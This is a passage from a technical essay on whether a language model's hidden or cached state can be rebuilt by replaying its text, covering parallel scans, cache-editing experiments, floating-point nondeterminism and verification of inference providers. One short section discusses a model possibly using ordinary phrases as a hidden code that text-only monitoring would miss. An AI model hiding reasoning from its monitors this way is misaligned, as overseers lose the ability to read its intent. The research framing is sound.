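Doubling the length of a text doubles the work in the recurrent layers but roughly quadruples the comparisons in the attention layers. For 10,000 tokens, each attention layer compares about 50 million pairs of positions, and for 20,000 tokens about 200 million. A text of 100,000 tokens would therefore take Qwen3.5-9B more than ten times the half-second estimated for 10,000, because its eight attention layers would take up a growing share of the time.

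Computing the state of a recurrent layer alone also involves a choice between using little memory and finishing quickly. *Laughing Hyena Distillery* (Massaroli, Poli and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to compute a state of $d$ numbers after a prompt of $T$ tokens, for state-space models that apply the same fixed matrices at every token.

| Method | Time grows with | Memory grows with |
|---|---|---|
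| One token after another | $dT$ | $d$ |
| Parallel scan on $d$ processors | $d \log_2 T$ | $dT$ |
| Fast Fourier transform | $T \log_2 T$ | $T$ |

The parallel scan works for Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, but the Fourier method doesn't, because it requires fixed matrices and the decay in these models changes with the text.

### Parallel scans

It seems that a recurrent state should require one step per token, since each state depends on the one before. A linear update allows a shortcut. Write one step as

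$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t$$

Applying two of these steps in a row gives

$$h_2 = a_2 a_1 h_0 + (a_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

Two steps combined have the same form as a single step, with multiplier $a_2 a_1$ and added term $a_2 b_1 + b_2$. Computing the combined step doesn't require $h_0$, so different processors can combine the steps for different parts of the text at the same time.

Suppose the invented model from earlier, where every $a$ is one half, receives the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1. One processor combines the first two steps into "multiply by ¼ and add 0.5", and another combines the last two into "multiply by ¼ and add 1.5". Applying the first result and then the second gives "multiply by 1/16 and add 1.625", because ¼ × 0.5 + 1.5 = 1.625. If the initial state is zero, the final state is therefore 1.625. Computing the states token by token gives 1, 0.5, 1.25 and 1.625, which ends at the same value.

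The scan took two rounds instead of four steps. Each further round doubles the length covered, so 10,000 tokens need 14 rounds and a million need 20. The scan lets more of the work within a layer happen at once, but it doesn't reduce the total arithmetic, and the layers still have to run one after another.

The combining step can take a lot of computation when each $a_t$ is a matrix, because multiplying two full $d$ by $d$ matrices takes about $d^3$ operations. Mamba-2 avoids this by making $a_t$ a single number for each head. Gated DeltaNet uses matrices with a special structure, and its software stores their products in a compact form.

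### Nonlinear recurrences

The shortcut fails when the old state goes through a nonlinear function. Suppose the update is $h_t = h_{t-1}^2 + x_t$. After two steps the state contains the fourth power of $h_0$, and after ten steps its 1,024th power. The combined step keeps getting more complicated, so combining steps in advance no longer saves work. *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues, 2025) cites results by Hyafil and Kung from about fifty years ago showing that parallel processors speed up linear recurrences but not nonlinear ones of this kind.

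Newton's method can still compute many nonlinear recurrences in parallel, by starting with a guess for every state and then correcting the guesses together. Each iteration replaces the update at each position with a linear approximation around the current guess. These approximations form a linear recurrence, which a parallel scan can solve, and the solution becomes the next guess.

For example, take the update $h_t = \tfrac{1}{4} h_{t-1}^2 + x_t$, start from zero and use the inputs 1, 0, 1. The correct states are 1, 0.25 and 1.015625. Newton's method proceeds like this:

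| Round | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial guess | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.015625 |

Each round makes at least one more state exact, apart from rounding error, so a text of $T$ tokens never needs more than $T$ rounds. Running all $T$ rounds would be slower than going token by token, because each round includes a whole scan. The method is only useful if the guesses get close enough after a few rounds, as they do here after two.

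Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, made this work for language models. They modified two older nonlinear designs, the GRU and the LSTM, so that the matrices in the scan had a simple structure. Three rounds were enough in all their tests. Their code ran up to 665 times faster than a plain token-by-token implementation. They trained models with seven billion weights that predicted about as well as transformers and Mamba-2 models of similar size. They warn that anyone with a new design must check again that a few rounds are enough.

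Gonzalez and colleagues explain when to expect this. Their measure is the largest Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$, the average rate at which a small difference between two states grows or shrinks:

$$\|h_t - h_t'\| \approx e^{\lambda t}\, \|h_0 - h_0'\|$$

If $\lambda$ is negative, differences shrink toward zero and the recurrence is called predictable. In the invented linear model, every difference halves at each token, so $\lambda = \ln \tfrac{1}{2} \approx -0.69$. If $\lambda$ is positive, small differences grow until the two states have little in common. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026), a guide to these methods, uses the same definition and points out that a better starting estimate helps surprisingly little when $\lambda$ is positive. With $\lambda = 1$, an estimate a thousand times more accurate stays useful for only about seven more steps.

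This is also why Newton's method converges slowly on such recurrences. A small error in an early state becomes a large one further on, so the later guesses stay wrong until the earlier ones are almost exact. For predictable recurrences, Gonzalez and colleagues show that the total time can grow as slowly as $(\log T)^2$, provided that any initial growth in the errors doesn't depend on the sequence length.

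The researchers tested the idea on nine chaotic systems from physics and other fields, each over 30,000 steps. Six needed more than 29,000 rounds, including the Lorenz system, a simple model of moving air, which needed all 30,000. For each system they also built a stable "observer", a second recurrence that reconstructs the full state from partial measurements. The observers needed 2 to 14 rounds. In a separate test on recurrent networks, the parallel method was about ten times faster than step-by-step computation when the network was predictable and about ten times slower when it was not.

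According to Gonzalez and colleagues, ParaRNN converges quickly because its developers limited the size of its weights, which keeps differences between states from growing. A network without such limits might be chaotic. Someone with the full input record could still recompute its states one token at a time, but 10,000 tokens would take 10,000 steps, as in the original run.

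## Whether recomputable state counts as memory beyond the text

If half a second of computation can rebuild the wiped model's state, it is debatable whether the model ever had a memory besides its text. People who agree on how the machinery works still disagree about this, partly because a state can be "hidden" in several senses:

- Informational: the weights and the full input record leave some doubt about what the state is.
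- Computational: a particular reader can't work out the state with the time and tools they have.
- Causal: the state affects what the model writes, so changing it would change the output even if the text so far stayed the same.

By the induction, the inputs and weights determine the recurrent state of Qwen3.5-9B, so the state isn't hidden in the informational sense. It is hidden in the causal sense and, for anyone who only reads the text, in the computational sense.

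### The argument that nothing lies outside the text

The dispute came up in a forum discussion under the 2023 post *AI romantic partners will harm society if they go unregulated*. One commenter warned people who wanted an AI companion that a language model has no memory apart from the text, which it rereads before every token. The commenter later called this misleading, because a key-value cache lets the model avoid rereading, and proposed the narrower claim that a chain of reasoning with more steps than the model has layers must pass through the text. Another commenter preferred the original warning because a cache only stores results that would be the same if recomputed, so the model behaves as though it were processing the whole text for the first time at every token.

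Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, give this argument a formal version. They treat a language model as a function $\mathcal{M}$ that takes a sequence of tokens $S_k$ and returns one more token, which the program appends to the sequence:

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$$

Levy and colleagues count the random seed for sampling as part of the call, so that $\mathcal{M}$ gives the same result every time. Only the tokens need to pass from one call to the next, because the model could rebuild everything else from them. They compare the model to someone solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word to the board each time.

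If the weights are fixed, the same argument extends by induction to recurrent networks, although the commenter who defended the original warning thought they might be different because they carry a hidden state. The hidden state is like a one-page notebook that the person at the whiteboard updates by a fixed rule after each new word. If the notebook is lost, the person can rebuild it by applying the rule again to the words on the board.

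Experiments support the argument for transformers. In *Knowledge Packs*, Pustovit (2026) computed the key-value cache for some background paragraphs and loaded it before asking a question about them. On 700 questions across two models with eight billion weights each, the models gave the same answers as when the paragraphs were in the prompt. Leaving out the chat template when computing the cache lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 65.2% to 59.2%. "The text" therefore has to mean the exact tokens, including the template's markers, because the same paragraphs produce a different state without them.

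Qasim and colleagues put the point in terms of conditional entropy. $H(A \mid B)$ is the average uncertainty about $A$ that remains for someone who knows $B$. In a full-attention layer, the entropy of the keys and values is zero given the layer's residual vectors. For a recurrent state, the induction gives

$$H(h_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_t, h_0, \theta) = 0$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. This holds under the same conditions as the induction.

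Some layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, including 29 of the 34 layers in Gemma 3 4B. Qasim and colleagues found that rebuilding a key in these layers also requires the token's position within the window. Counting the tokens gives that position, so the text still determines the key.

### What a reader with limited computation can work out

Zero conditional entropy means only that a reader who can carry out any computation could recover the hidden state. Each of Qwen3.5-9B's nine billion weights requires roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so processing 10,000 tokens takes about 180 trillion operations. A person doing one operation per second by hand would need more than five million years.

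Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, developed a measure that takes such limits into account. They start from the set of prediction methods that a reader can use, which they call the predictive family $\mathcal{V}$. Each method $f$ looks at some information $x$ and assigns a probability to every possible value of $y$, the thing the reader wants to know. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the average surprise under the best method in the set:

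$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big]$$

The usable information is the amount by which seeing $X$ reduces that uncertainty, compared with seeing nothing ($\varnothing$):

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

The reader must be free to ignore $x$, so that extra information can't make the predictions worse. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible method, these formulas reduce to Shannon entropy and mutual information.

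A text can determine a recurrent model's state completely and still give a particular reader no usable information about it. For example, a model's state could be a single bit that starts at 0 and flips whenever the input is 1. The model reads three independent inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Someone who uses all three knows the state for certain, so the conditional entropy is zero. For a reader whose methods can each use only two of the inputs, the state is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, whichever two they use. Their uncertainty remains one bit, the same as if they had read nothing, so the usable information is zero.

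With a real model, the answer also depends on the reader. Someone with the weights of Qwen3.5-9B and a graphics processor can run the replay program and recover the whole state from the text. Someone who can only read the text, or who lacks the weights of a closed model, can recover very little of it.

Xu and colleagues illustrate their measure with an encrypted message. Anyone who knew the public key could decrypt it with unlimited computing time, so in Shannon's terms the message is as informative as the plain text, but in practice it is almost useless until it is decrypted. Replay makes information usable in a similar way but is far easier than breaking a code, since anyone with the weights can do it.

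Even then, a reader may not understand the state. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can contain a lot of information about something, but in such a nonlinear form that little of it is usable. Someone who wants to know whether the model is about to refuse a request still needs a way to work that out from the state's millions of numbers.

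Levy and colleagues hold that the tokens contain the whole state, but they also argue that people can misunderstand the tokens by reading them as English. Their example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, each from all the earlier ones. The list contains everything the program needs to continue, but doesn't show how it calculates them. A program that worked out two numbers at a time and wrote down only the second would leave 1, 5, 42. Another could add 10 to each number when writing it and subtract 10 when reading it back, leaving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. A reader with only the list may get the missing or disguised numbers wrong, though anyone with the program can find them by running it.

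A later forum argument depended on the same difference between information and computation. Lunt rejected a forecast of very fast AI progress in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, and argued in the ensuing discussion that language models lose useful intermediate results between tokens. In Lunt's example, a feed-forward network (the part of a layer that processes each position separately) finds a cure for cancer but passes on only a narrow summary, so it has to find the cure again at the next token.

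Other commenters replied that attention gives later tokens access to what the lower layers passed on at earlier positions, and that no information is lost because the discarded numbers depend only on inputs that are still available. Lunt answered that the complaint was about repeated computation, not lost information. It is still fair to ask how much work models repeat this way, although one commenter thought the repetition might not matter much because each feed-forward network is only a layer or two deep.

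### Changing the state while the text stays the same

The causal role of a state becomes visible when someone changes it directly. Pustovit did this using pairs of code examples, in which one version handled errors carefully and the other was sloppy. The difference between their cached values gives a direction, which Pustovit added to the cached values of a new prompt:

$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(V_{\text{careful}} - V_{\text{sloppy}})$$

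The prompt and the cached keys stayed the same, but the output changed. Pustovit scored the models' code on 15 programming tasks from 0 to 9 for defensive habits such as checking inputs:

| Model | No edit | Edited values | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B ($\alpha = 2$) | 0.60 | 1.93 | 3.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B ($\alpha = 1.5$) | 1.47 | 2.47 | 3.80 |

The edit worked, but less well than giving the models the examples as text. It was also fragile. At $\alpha = 3$, only 20% of Qwen3-8B's outputs were valid code. These figures are a rough guide to the size of the effect, because there were few tasks and the scores only count patterns in the code.

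Pustovit states that no text could produce the edited cache, and a short argument supports this. In the first layer, a token's key depends only on the token and its position. The edit doesn't change the keys, so if no two tokens share a first-layer key, only the original prompt could produce them. But that prompt produces the original values, which differ from those in the edited cache.

At 32 bits per number, the recurrent state matrices of Qwen3.5-9B have about $2^{400{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. There are fewer than $2^{180{,}000}$ texts of 10,000 tokens, so almost none of those settings can come from a text of that length.

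Editing a hidden state can change what the model computes next, even if unedited states can be recovered from the text. In the invented model $h_t = \tfrac{1}{2} h_{t-1} + x_t$, starting from $h_0 = 0$, the inputs 1, 0, 1 give a state of 1.25. If someone changes that state to 2 and the next input is 1, the model computes $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 2 + 1 = 2$. Replaying the four inputs without the edit gives 1.625. To get 2, the replay must repeat the edit at the same point, so the edit counts as an input and a full input record has to include it.

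An unedited state also has a causal role, because in a purely recurrent model earlier text can affect later output only through the current state. Qasim and colleagues tested the corresponding property in transformers by copying the residual vectors from a run on one task into a run on another. At every layer, the output probabilities exactly matched those of the run that supplied the vectors.

Some researchers have also used edits to test whether a model can report on its own state. According to *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, Lindsey (2026) extracted a vector for a concept, added it to the model's residual stream and then questioned the model. The replication did not reproduce the result on Llama 3.1 405B. It tentatively concludes that the ability comes from the way Anthropic trains its largest Claude models after pretraining, and that other chat models don't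 generally have it.

In the experiments in *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, some of the prompts first explained how information flows through the cache, using a summary of a post by Janus. A transformer does have many routes for this. If each step moves information one position later or one layer up, there are

$$\binom{m+n}{n}$$

routes to a point $m$ positions later and $n$ layers higher. For ten positions and ten layers, that makes 184,756. The number of routes doesn't show that models use them to report on themselves, and a replay would reproduce whatever travelled along them.

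### Whether a character persists between tokens

If the text and the weights determine the hidden state, a model's character persists between tokens because the same weights process a text that contains the character's earlier words. The commenter who warned users of AI companions concluded that anyone who wants to keep a companion should save the weights and the context. By this reasoning, wiping the hidden state and replaying the text would not change the character.

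It is less certain that a reader can judge the character from the transcript. Levy and colleagues suggest that the model might use a phrase like "I need to reconsider this approach" as a code for something else. They also suggest that this might be uncommon, because training on human text may favour using words in their ordinary meaning.

Pustovit's edits show that a trait can influence the output even if nothing in the prompt accounts for it. On 200 factual questions, a shift towards a formal style with $\alpha = 0.7$ lengthened Qwen3-8B's answers from 35 to 45 words on average, while accuracy stayed at about 73%. Replaying the text without the edit would remove the edit's direct influence, but any formal answers the model had already written would still be in the text and might make later answers more formal too. Pustovit used separate questions, so the experiment doesn't show how long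 the style would last in a conversation.

These arguments concern behaviour. Neither the entropy equation nor the edits can show whether a character could also have experiences that continue from one token to the next.

### Which disagreements are verbal

Whether a recomputable hidden state counts as memory depends mostly on how "memory" is defined. It doesn't count if memory means information that the text and weights don't supply, but it does if memory means numbers that the model keeps and uses later. People who disagree about the definition can still expect the same results from a replay or an edit.

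The literature on usable information contains a similar disagreement. Xu and colleagues write that computation can create usable information, while *Data Checklist* (2024) describes computed features as making existing information more usable without creating any. Both use the same measure, so they would get the same number in any given case.

Other disagreements are substantive because they lead to different predictions. One is about how well people or monitoring software can predict a model's behaviour from its text alone, compared with its text and state together, which researchers can measure for a given set of prediction methods. Another is about whether models can detect and report changes to their own states. Lindsey's result and the attempted replication on Llama differ on this.

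People can also disagree about whether a particular model's state came from the text they have. To settle that, they need to know whether anyone edited the state, what other input the model received, and whether its weights changed.

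## When replay does not reproduce the same numbers

The proof that a replay gives the original state assumes that both runs do the same arithmetic. But they can round differently, so replaying the 10,000-token transcript may give a slightly different state from the one the operator wiped. Whether that difference matters depends mostly on whether it grows or shrinks as the model processes more text.

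### Sums that depend on their order

Computers store most of the numbers in a language model in floating-point form, with a mantissa that holds a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the scale. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

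The same thing happens in bf16, a 16-bit format that many language models use and that keeps only eight significant binary digits. There, 256 + 1 gives 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice still gives 256, while adding 2 once gives 258. Programs that multiply matrices usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which reduces these errors but doesn't remove them.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example with eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different results, all within $10^{-16}$ of zero.

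### What sets the order

The kernels (small programs that run on the graphics processor) used in a model's forward pass add numbers in a fixed order, and multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times gave identical results every time. For text generation, Thinking Machines Lab therefore rejects the common explanation that results differ because the order of additions depends on which of the processor's many parallel cores finishes first.

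However, the fixed order of addition can depend on the batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. Suppose a kernel must add 100 numbers for each request. With 500 requests, every core is busy, so each adds all 100 numbers for its own requests. With one request, most cores would sit idle, so the kernel may split the 100 numbers into five groups of 20 and add the five subtotals. Both methods are correct, but they round differently. In one test, Thinking Machines Lab multiplied a row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows. The results for that row differed by up to 1,669. Each result was a sum of 4,096 products, and each product could be as large as a million.

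A user's transcript does not record who else was using the server or how the server divided the text. For example, an attention kernel might work through keys in blocks of 32. If 80 keys are already in the cache and 48 are new, a kernel that handles them separately needs three blocks for the old keys and two for the new ones. Processing all 128 together takes four blocks, so the grouping and the rounding change. This can affect a replay even on an otherwise idle machine, because the original run generated its answer token by token and the replay prefills everything.

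In a recurrent layer, working in chunks changes the individual operations as well as their order. Suppose a state of 9 decays by a factor of 0.93 at each of two tokens, and the computer keeps two digits:

- Token by token, 9 × 0.93 = 8.37 rounds to 8.4, and 8.4 × 0.93 = 7.812 rounds to 7.8.
- In a chunk, the program first combines the two factors. 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.8649 rounds to 0.86, and 9 × 0.86 = 7.74 rounds to 7.7.

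The exact answer is 7.7841.

The numbers can also vary with the hardware and software. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) lists the GPU type, the library version, the attention implementation and the number of GPUs that share a layer. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward networks, the differences can be larger than rounding error. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) notes that the networks a token passes through can depend on the other requests in the batch.

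None of this makes the original state random. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a server gives the same outputs if it receives exactly the same set of requests. An operator who had logged how the server grouped every request could therefore repeat the original arithmetic on the same equipment, but someone with only their own transcript could not.

### One prompt, 1,000 times

To see how much these differences affect the text, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They set the temperature to 0, so the program always took the most probable token and used no random numbers. The model still produced 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

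All the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. After Feynman's date of birth, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". From that point the model was processing different text in the two groups, and later differences split them further.

Thinking Machines Lab then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which group the numbers for a request the same way however many other requests there are. For attention over 1,000 keys, such a kernel always uses three groups of 256 and one of 232, while an ordinary kernel would divide the keys according to the number of cores available. With the new kernels, all 1,000 completions were the same. This supports the explanation, because only the grouping had changed.

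The fix made generation slower. On a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the best batch-invariant version, which Thinking Machines Lab had made little effort to optimize. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, another widely used serving program, built a deterministic mode on the batch-invariant kernels.

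The 80 completions overstate the problem for replay. In the experiment, the model chose every token again, so a tiny difference could change a token and everything after it. A replay takes each token from the transcript, so it stays on the original text even where the model would now choose a different token, and the state differs only by rounding.

Even small numerical differences can matter if enough other work builds on them. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates answers and another recomputes the probabilities of the same tokens to train the model, which is a kind of replay. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics problems without correcting for the mismatch between the two programs, the model's reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the lab added a correction, and also without a correction when it made the two programs compute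 bit-for-bit identical probabilities.

### Measured differences

*ParaTTT* (Loo, Tumma and colleagues, 2026) ran Gated DeltaNet over the same documents in bf16, once in chunks and once token by token. The two runs agreed on the most probable next token at 99.0 to 99.3% of positions. At that rate, the most probable token would differ at 70 to 100 positions in 10,000. This rate doesn't measure how far apart the states are, because a very small change in the state can swap two nearly tied candidates, while even a fairly large change can leave the top token the same when it is far ahead.

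Kim and colleagues made a similar comparison on SmolLM2-135M, a small transformer. They processed a 16-token text once in a single pass and once token by token with a key-value cache. The largest difference between the outputs was $1.85 \times 10^{-4}$. This exceeded the threshold of $10^{-4}$, so the comparison reported a fault even though the model was working correctly. The faults they inserted on purpose caused differences of around 10, so a higher threshold would have separated the two cases.

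Ong and colleagues report the most detailed figures. They had Llama-3.1-8B generate text token by token, then processed the same text again in a single pass and compared the last layer's activations (internal values) from the two runs. At the 2,048th generated token of 2,000 texts, 91.5% of the 8.2 million values had the same exponent in both runs. Among the 128 largest values in each text, 99.5% did.

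Small values differ more often because many of them are the difference between two large, nearly equal numbers. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so it calculates 1,004 − 1,000 as 0 instead of 4. A small absolute error can therefore change a small value completely but barely affect a large one.

### Whether rounding errors grow or fade

Each token adds a little rounding error to the state, so a long text could in principle make the replay drift far from the original. Let $e_t$ be the distance between the original and the replayed state after token $t$. Suppose that rounding adds a difference of at most $\varepsilon$ at each token, and that the update multiplies any existing gap by at most $\rho$, the contraction factor. Then

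$$e_t \le \rho\, e_{t-1} + \varepsilon$$

Both runs start from the same state, so $e_0 = 0$. After one token the gap is at most $\varepsilon$, after two at most $\varepsilon + \rho\varepsilon$, and in general

$$e_t \le \varepsilon\,(1 + \rho + \dots + \rho^{t-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{1-\rho^t}{1-\rho}$$

If $\rho$ is below 1, this can never exceed

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\rho}$$

In the invented model, which halves its old state at every token, the gap stays below $2\varepsilon$. With $\rho = 0.99$, it stays below $100\varepsilon$ whether the text has 10,000 tokens or a million, because old errors shrink as new ones are added. At that value of $\rho$, an error from 500 tokens ago has shrunk to less than 1% of its original size.

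If gaps instead grow by 1% at each token, the error from the first token is about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 tokens, because $1.01^{1000} \approx 21{,}000$. Adding up the errors from all 1,000 tokens gives about 2.1 million $\varepsilon$. For a state of size 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, where one rounding error is at most about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, the total is about 0.125. Another 300 tokens would make the estimated gap larger than the state itself, and the replay would no longer be useful for recovering the original.

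If gaps neither shrink nor grow, the bound is $t\varepsilon$, which gives $10{,}000\varepsilon$ for the wiped model's text.

Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet can't amplify a gap in this way if both runs receive the same layer inputs, because the decay factor $\alpha_t$ is at most 1 and Gated DeltaNet's erasing step can only shrink a gap further. Loo and colleagues measured $\alpha_t$ on ordinary text in models that use the same decay mechanism as Gated DeltaNet. The median $\alpha_t$ was 0.96 in a typical layer and 0.998 in the slowest-forgetting layer. Using these values as $\rho$ gives bounds of $25\varepsilon$ and $500\varepsilon$. These are only typical values, since some heads within a layer forget more slowly than the median, and their errors last longer.

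Above the first layer, the two runs no longer receive exactly the same inputs, because the layers below have made rounding errors of their own. If these input differences change the new state by at most $\delta$ at each token, the bound becomes

$$\frac{\varepsilon + \delta}{1-\rho}$$

The errors can therefore build up from one layer to the next, and $\delta$ may be much larger than $\varepsilon$ near the top of the stack. But the number of layers is fixed, so this alone doesn't make the error grow with the length of the text. In a hybrid model, $\delta$ also includes errors from the attention layers, whose cached keys and values don't fade. Ong and colleagues found that the errors in their transformers increased only moderately at later positions.

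The Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$, the average rate at which gaps grow or shrink, describes the same behaviour. A contraction factor of 0.99 corresponds to $\lambda \approx -0.01$, and growth of 1% per token to $\lambda \approx +0.01$. *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (2024) uses Lyapunov exponents to study how the state of Mamba, the predecessor of Mamba-2, responds to small changes such as those from mixing number formats. As its title indicates, the paper describes Mamba as stable. It also mentions earlier work that used Lyapunov exponents to determine when older recurrent networks, such as the LSTM and GRU, become chaotic.

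Even with the full input record, a replay recovers a chaotic network's hidden state only if it rounds exactly as the original run did. Wang and Wang's replay from logged layer inputs does this, but only for recurrent layers.

### Telling rounding from a different model

Some people replay transcripts to check companies that run models for others. A provider might secretly quantize the model (store its weights with fewer bits) to save money, or it might have a bug. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and kept the service from choosing the most probable tokens. A verifier who reruns the text will almost always find small differences, and has to work out whether rounding explains them.

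A cryptographic proof would settle the matter, but Ong and colleagues calculate that a leading method would take weeks for a 2,000-token answer. Their own method, TOPLOC, relies on the finding that large activations survive rounding best:

1. While generating text, the provider records the 128 largest activations in the last layer, along with their positions, once every 32 tokens.
2. It encodes them as the coefficients of a polynomial. This takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for all the last-layer activations of 32 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B.
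3. The verifier processes the finished text in a single pass and compares the activations at the same positions.
4. For bf16, the verifier accepts the record if no more than 38 exponents differ and, where the exponents match, the mantissas are close on average. The mean difference may be at most 10 and the median at most 8, on a scale from 0 to 127.

Honest runs stayed within these limits even when the provider and verifier used different graphics processors or attention kernels. The method also detected every change of model, prompt or number format that Ong and colleagues tried. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used TOPLOC to check text generated by untrusted computers while training a language model. Verifying a batch was up to 100 times faster than generating it. The verifiers could check a random sample of batches because the computers' operators didn't know which ones would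 be checked.

Karvonen and colleagues object that TOPLOC uses the same limits for every model and so misses subtler changes, such as quantization. The limits do leave a lot of room. They allow 38 of the 128 largest values, about 30%, to have a different exponent, while only 0.5% did in the measurement above.

Their alternative, Token-DiFR, needs only the text and the random seed. To choose a token at temperature $T$, many serving programs take each candidate's logit $\ell_i$ (the score that determines its probability), add random noise $g_i$ scaled by the temperature, and pick the candidate with the highest total:

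$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

A verifier with the same seed can generate the same noise, so any disagreement about the token must come from the logits. The verifier then calculates how far the provider's token $t^*$ falls short of the best total:

$$\text{score} = \max_i z_i - z_{t^*}$$

Suppose the verifier's totals are 5.02 for "Queens", 5.00 for "New" and 2.10 for "Paris". The score is 0 if the provider's text contains "Queens", 0.02 if it contains "New" and 2.92 if it contains "Paris". Rounding could easily explain a score of 0.02, but almost certainly not one of 2.92.

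In honest runs, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. But over 95% often still matched when the model was slightly altered, so the verifier has to average scores over many tokens. About 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly. Detecting 8-bit compression of the key-value cache alone was harder and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues ran the correct model on several kinds of hardware to find out how much disagreement is normal. Including more setups makes false accusations less likely but can cause the test to miss small changes. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, combining different graphics processors made the basic version of the test miss a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. It detected the change within a few thousand tokens when both sides used the same setup.

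In one of these honest setups, Qwen3-30B-A3B run in Hugging Face's software, the largest deviations were about as big as those from compressing the cache to 8 bits. The paper left this setup out of its main comparison and concluded that users must decide for themselves whether to accept such a difference. This seems right, because quantization is itself a form of rounding, so the size of a mismatch can show that two computations differ but not whether the difference is acceptable.

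Karvonen and colleagues also tested Activation-DiFR, which compares activations directly. The provider multiplies the activations by a random matrix to compress thousands of values into a fingerprint of, for example, 8 or 32 numbers, and the verifier does the same in the replay. Large differences between activations nearly always produce large differences between fingerprints. The method detected 4-bit quantization from just two tokens, because quantization changes the activations even when the chosen token stays the same. The method can't show that the model chose the text, since a provider could write anything and then compute matching fingerprints. This doesn't matter for state recovery, because the state depends on the tokens regardless of who chose them.

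Both groups tested only transformers, but a fingerprint should work for a recurrent state too. If the operator had used a random matrix to compute a few dozen numbers from the state, and saved them before wiping it, anyone with the same matrix could replay the transcript and check how close their state was to the original.

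## Randomness that the text does not record

Random numbers, like rounding, can make a replay differ from the original run. Some models draw random numbers while they run, and a replay will usually draw different ones. Whether this changes the recovered state depends on where the random numbers enter the computation.

### How sampling discards its noise

The random numbers that choose a token affect later states only through that token, as the proof showed. Many serving programs choose the token by adding random noise $g_i$ to each token's logit $\ell_i$ and picking the highest total, so the chosen token preserves little of the randomness. This method is called Gumbel-max when the noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, a fixed bell-like curve.

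In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) restate the theorem that the method picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigns to it.

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, A with logit 1 and B with logit 0. The model then gives A a probability of 73% and B 27%. Three possible draws are:

| Noise for A | Noise for B | Total for A | Total for B | Token |
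|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | A |
| −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | A |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 | B |

The sampler picks A whenever B's noise exceeds A's by less than 1, so a reader who sees A can infer only that the noise met this condition. In the invented model $h_t = \tfrac{1}{2}h_{t-1} + x_t$, A is the input 1 and B is the input 0. The first two draws both produce A, so either one changes a state of 0.5 to 1.25. The reader can't tell which draw occurred but can still compute the right state.

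To write 10,000 tokens this way, Qwen3.5-9B would use about 2.5 billion noise values, one for each vocabulary entry at each step. The resulting 22 kilobytes of text can't preserve them.

A reader can still generate noise that fits the text. Ravfogel and colleagues do this with a method called hindsight Gumbel sampling. If the text contains A, the steps are:

1. Draw the winning total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by $\log \sum_i e^{\ell_i}$, which is 1.31 in the example.
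2. Draw B's total from its own distribution, cut off at the winning total.
3. Subtract the logits from the totals to get the noise.

This draws one of the many sets of noise that could have produced the text, each with the right probability, but the set drawn is almost certainly not the original.

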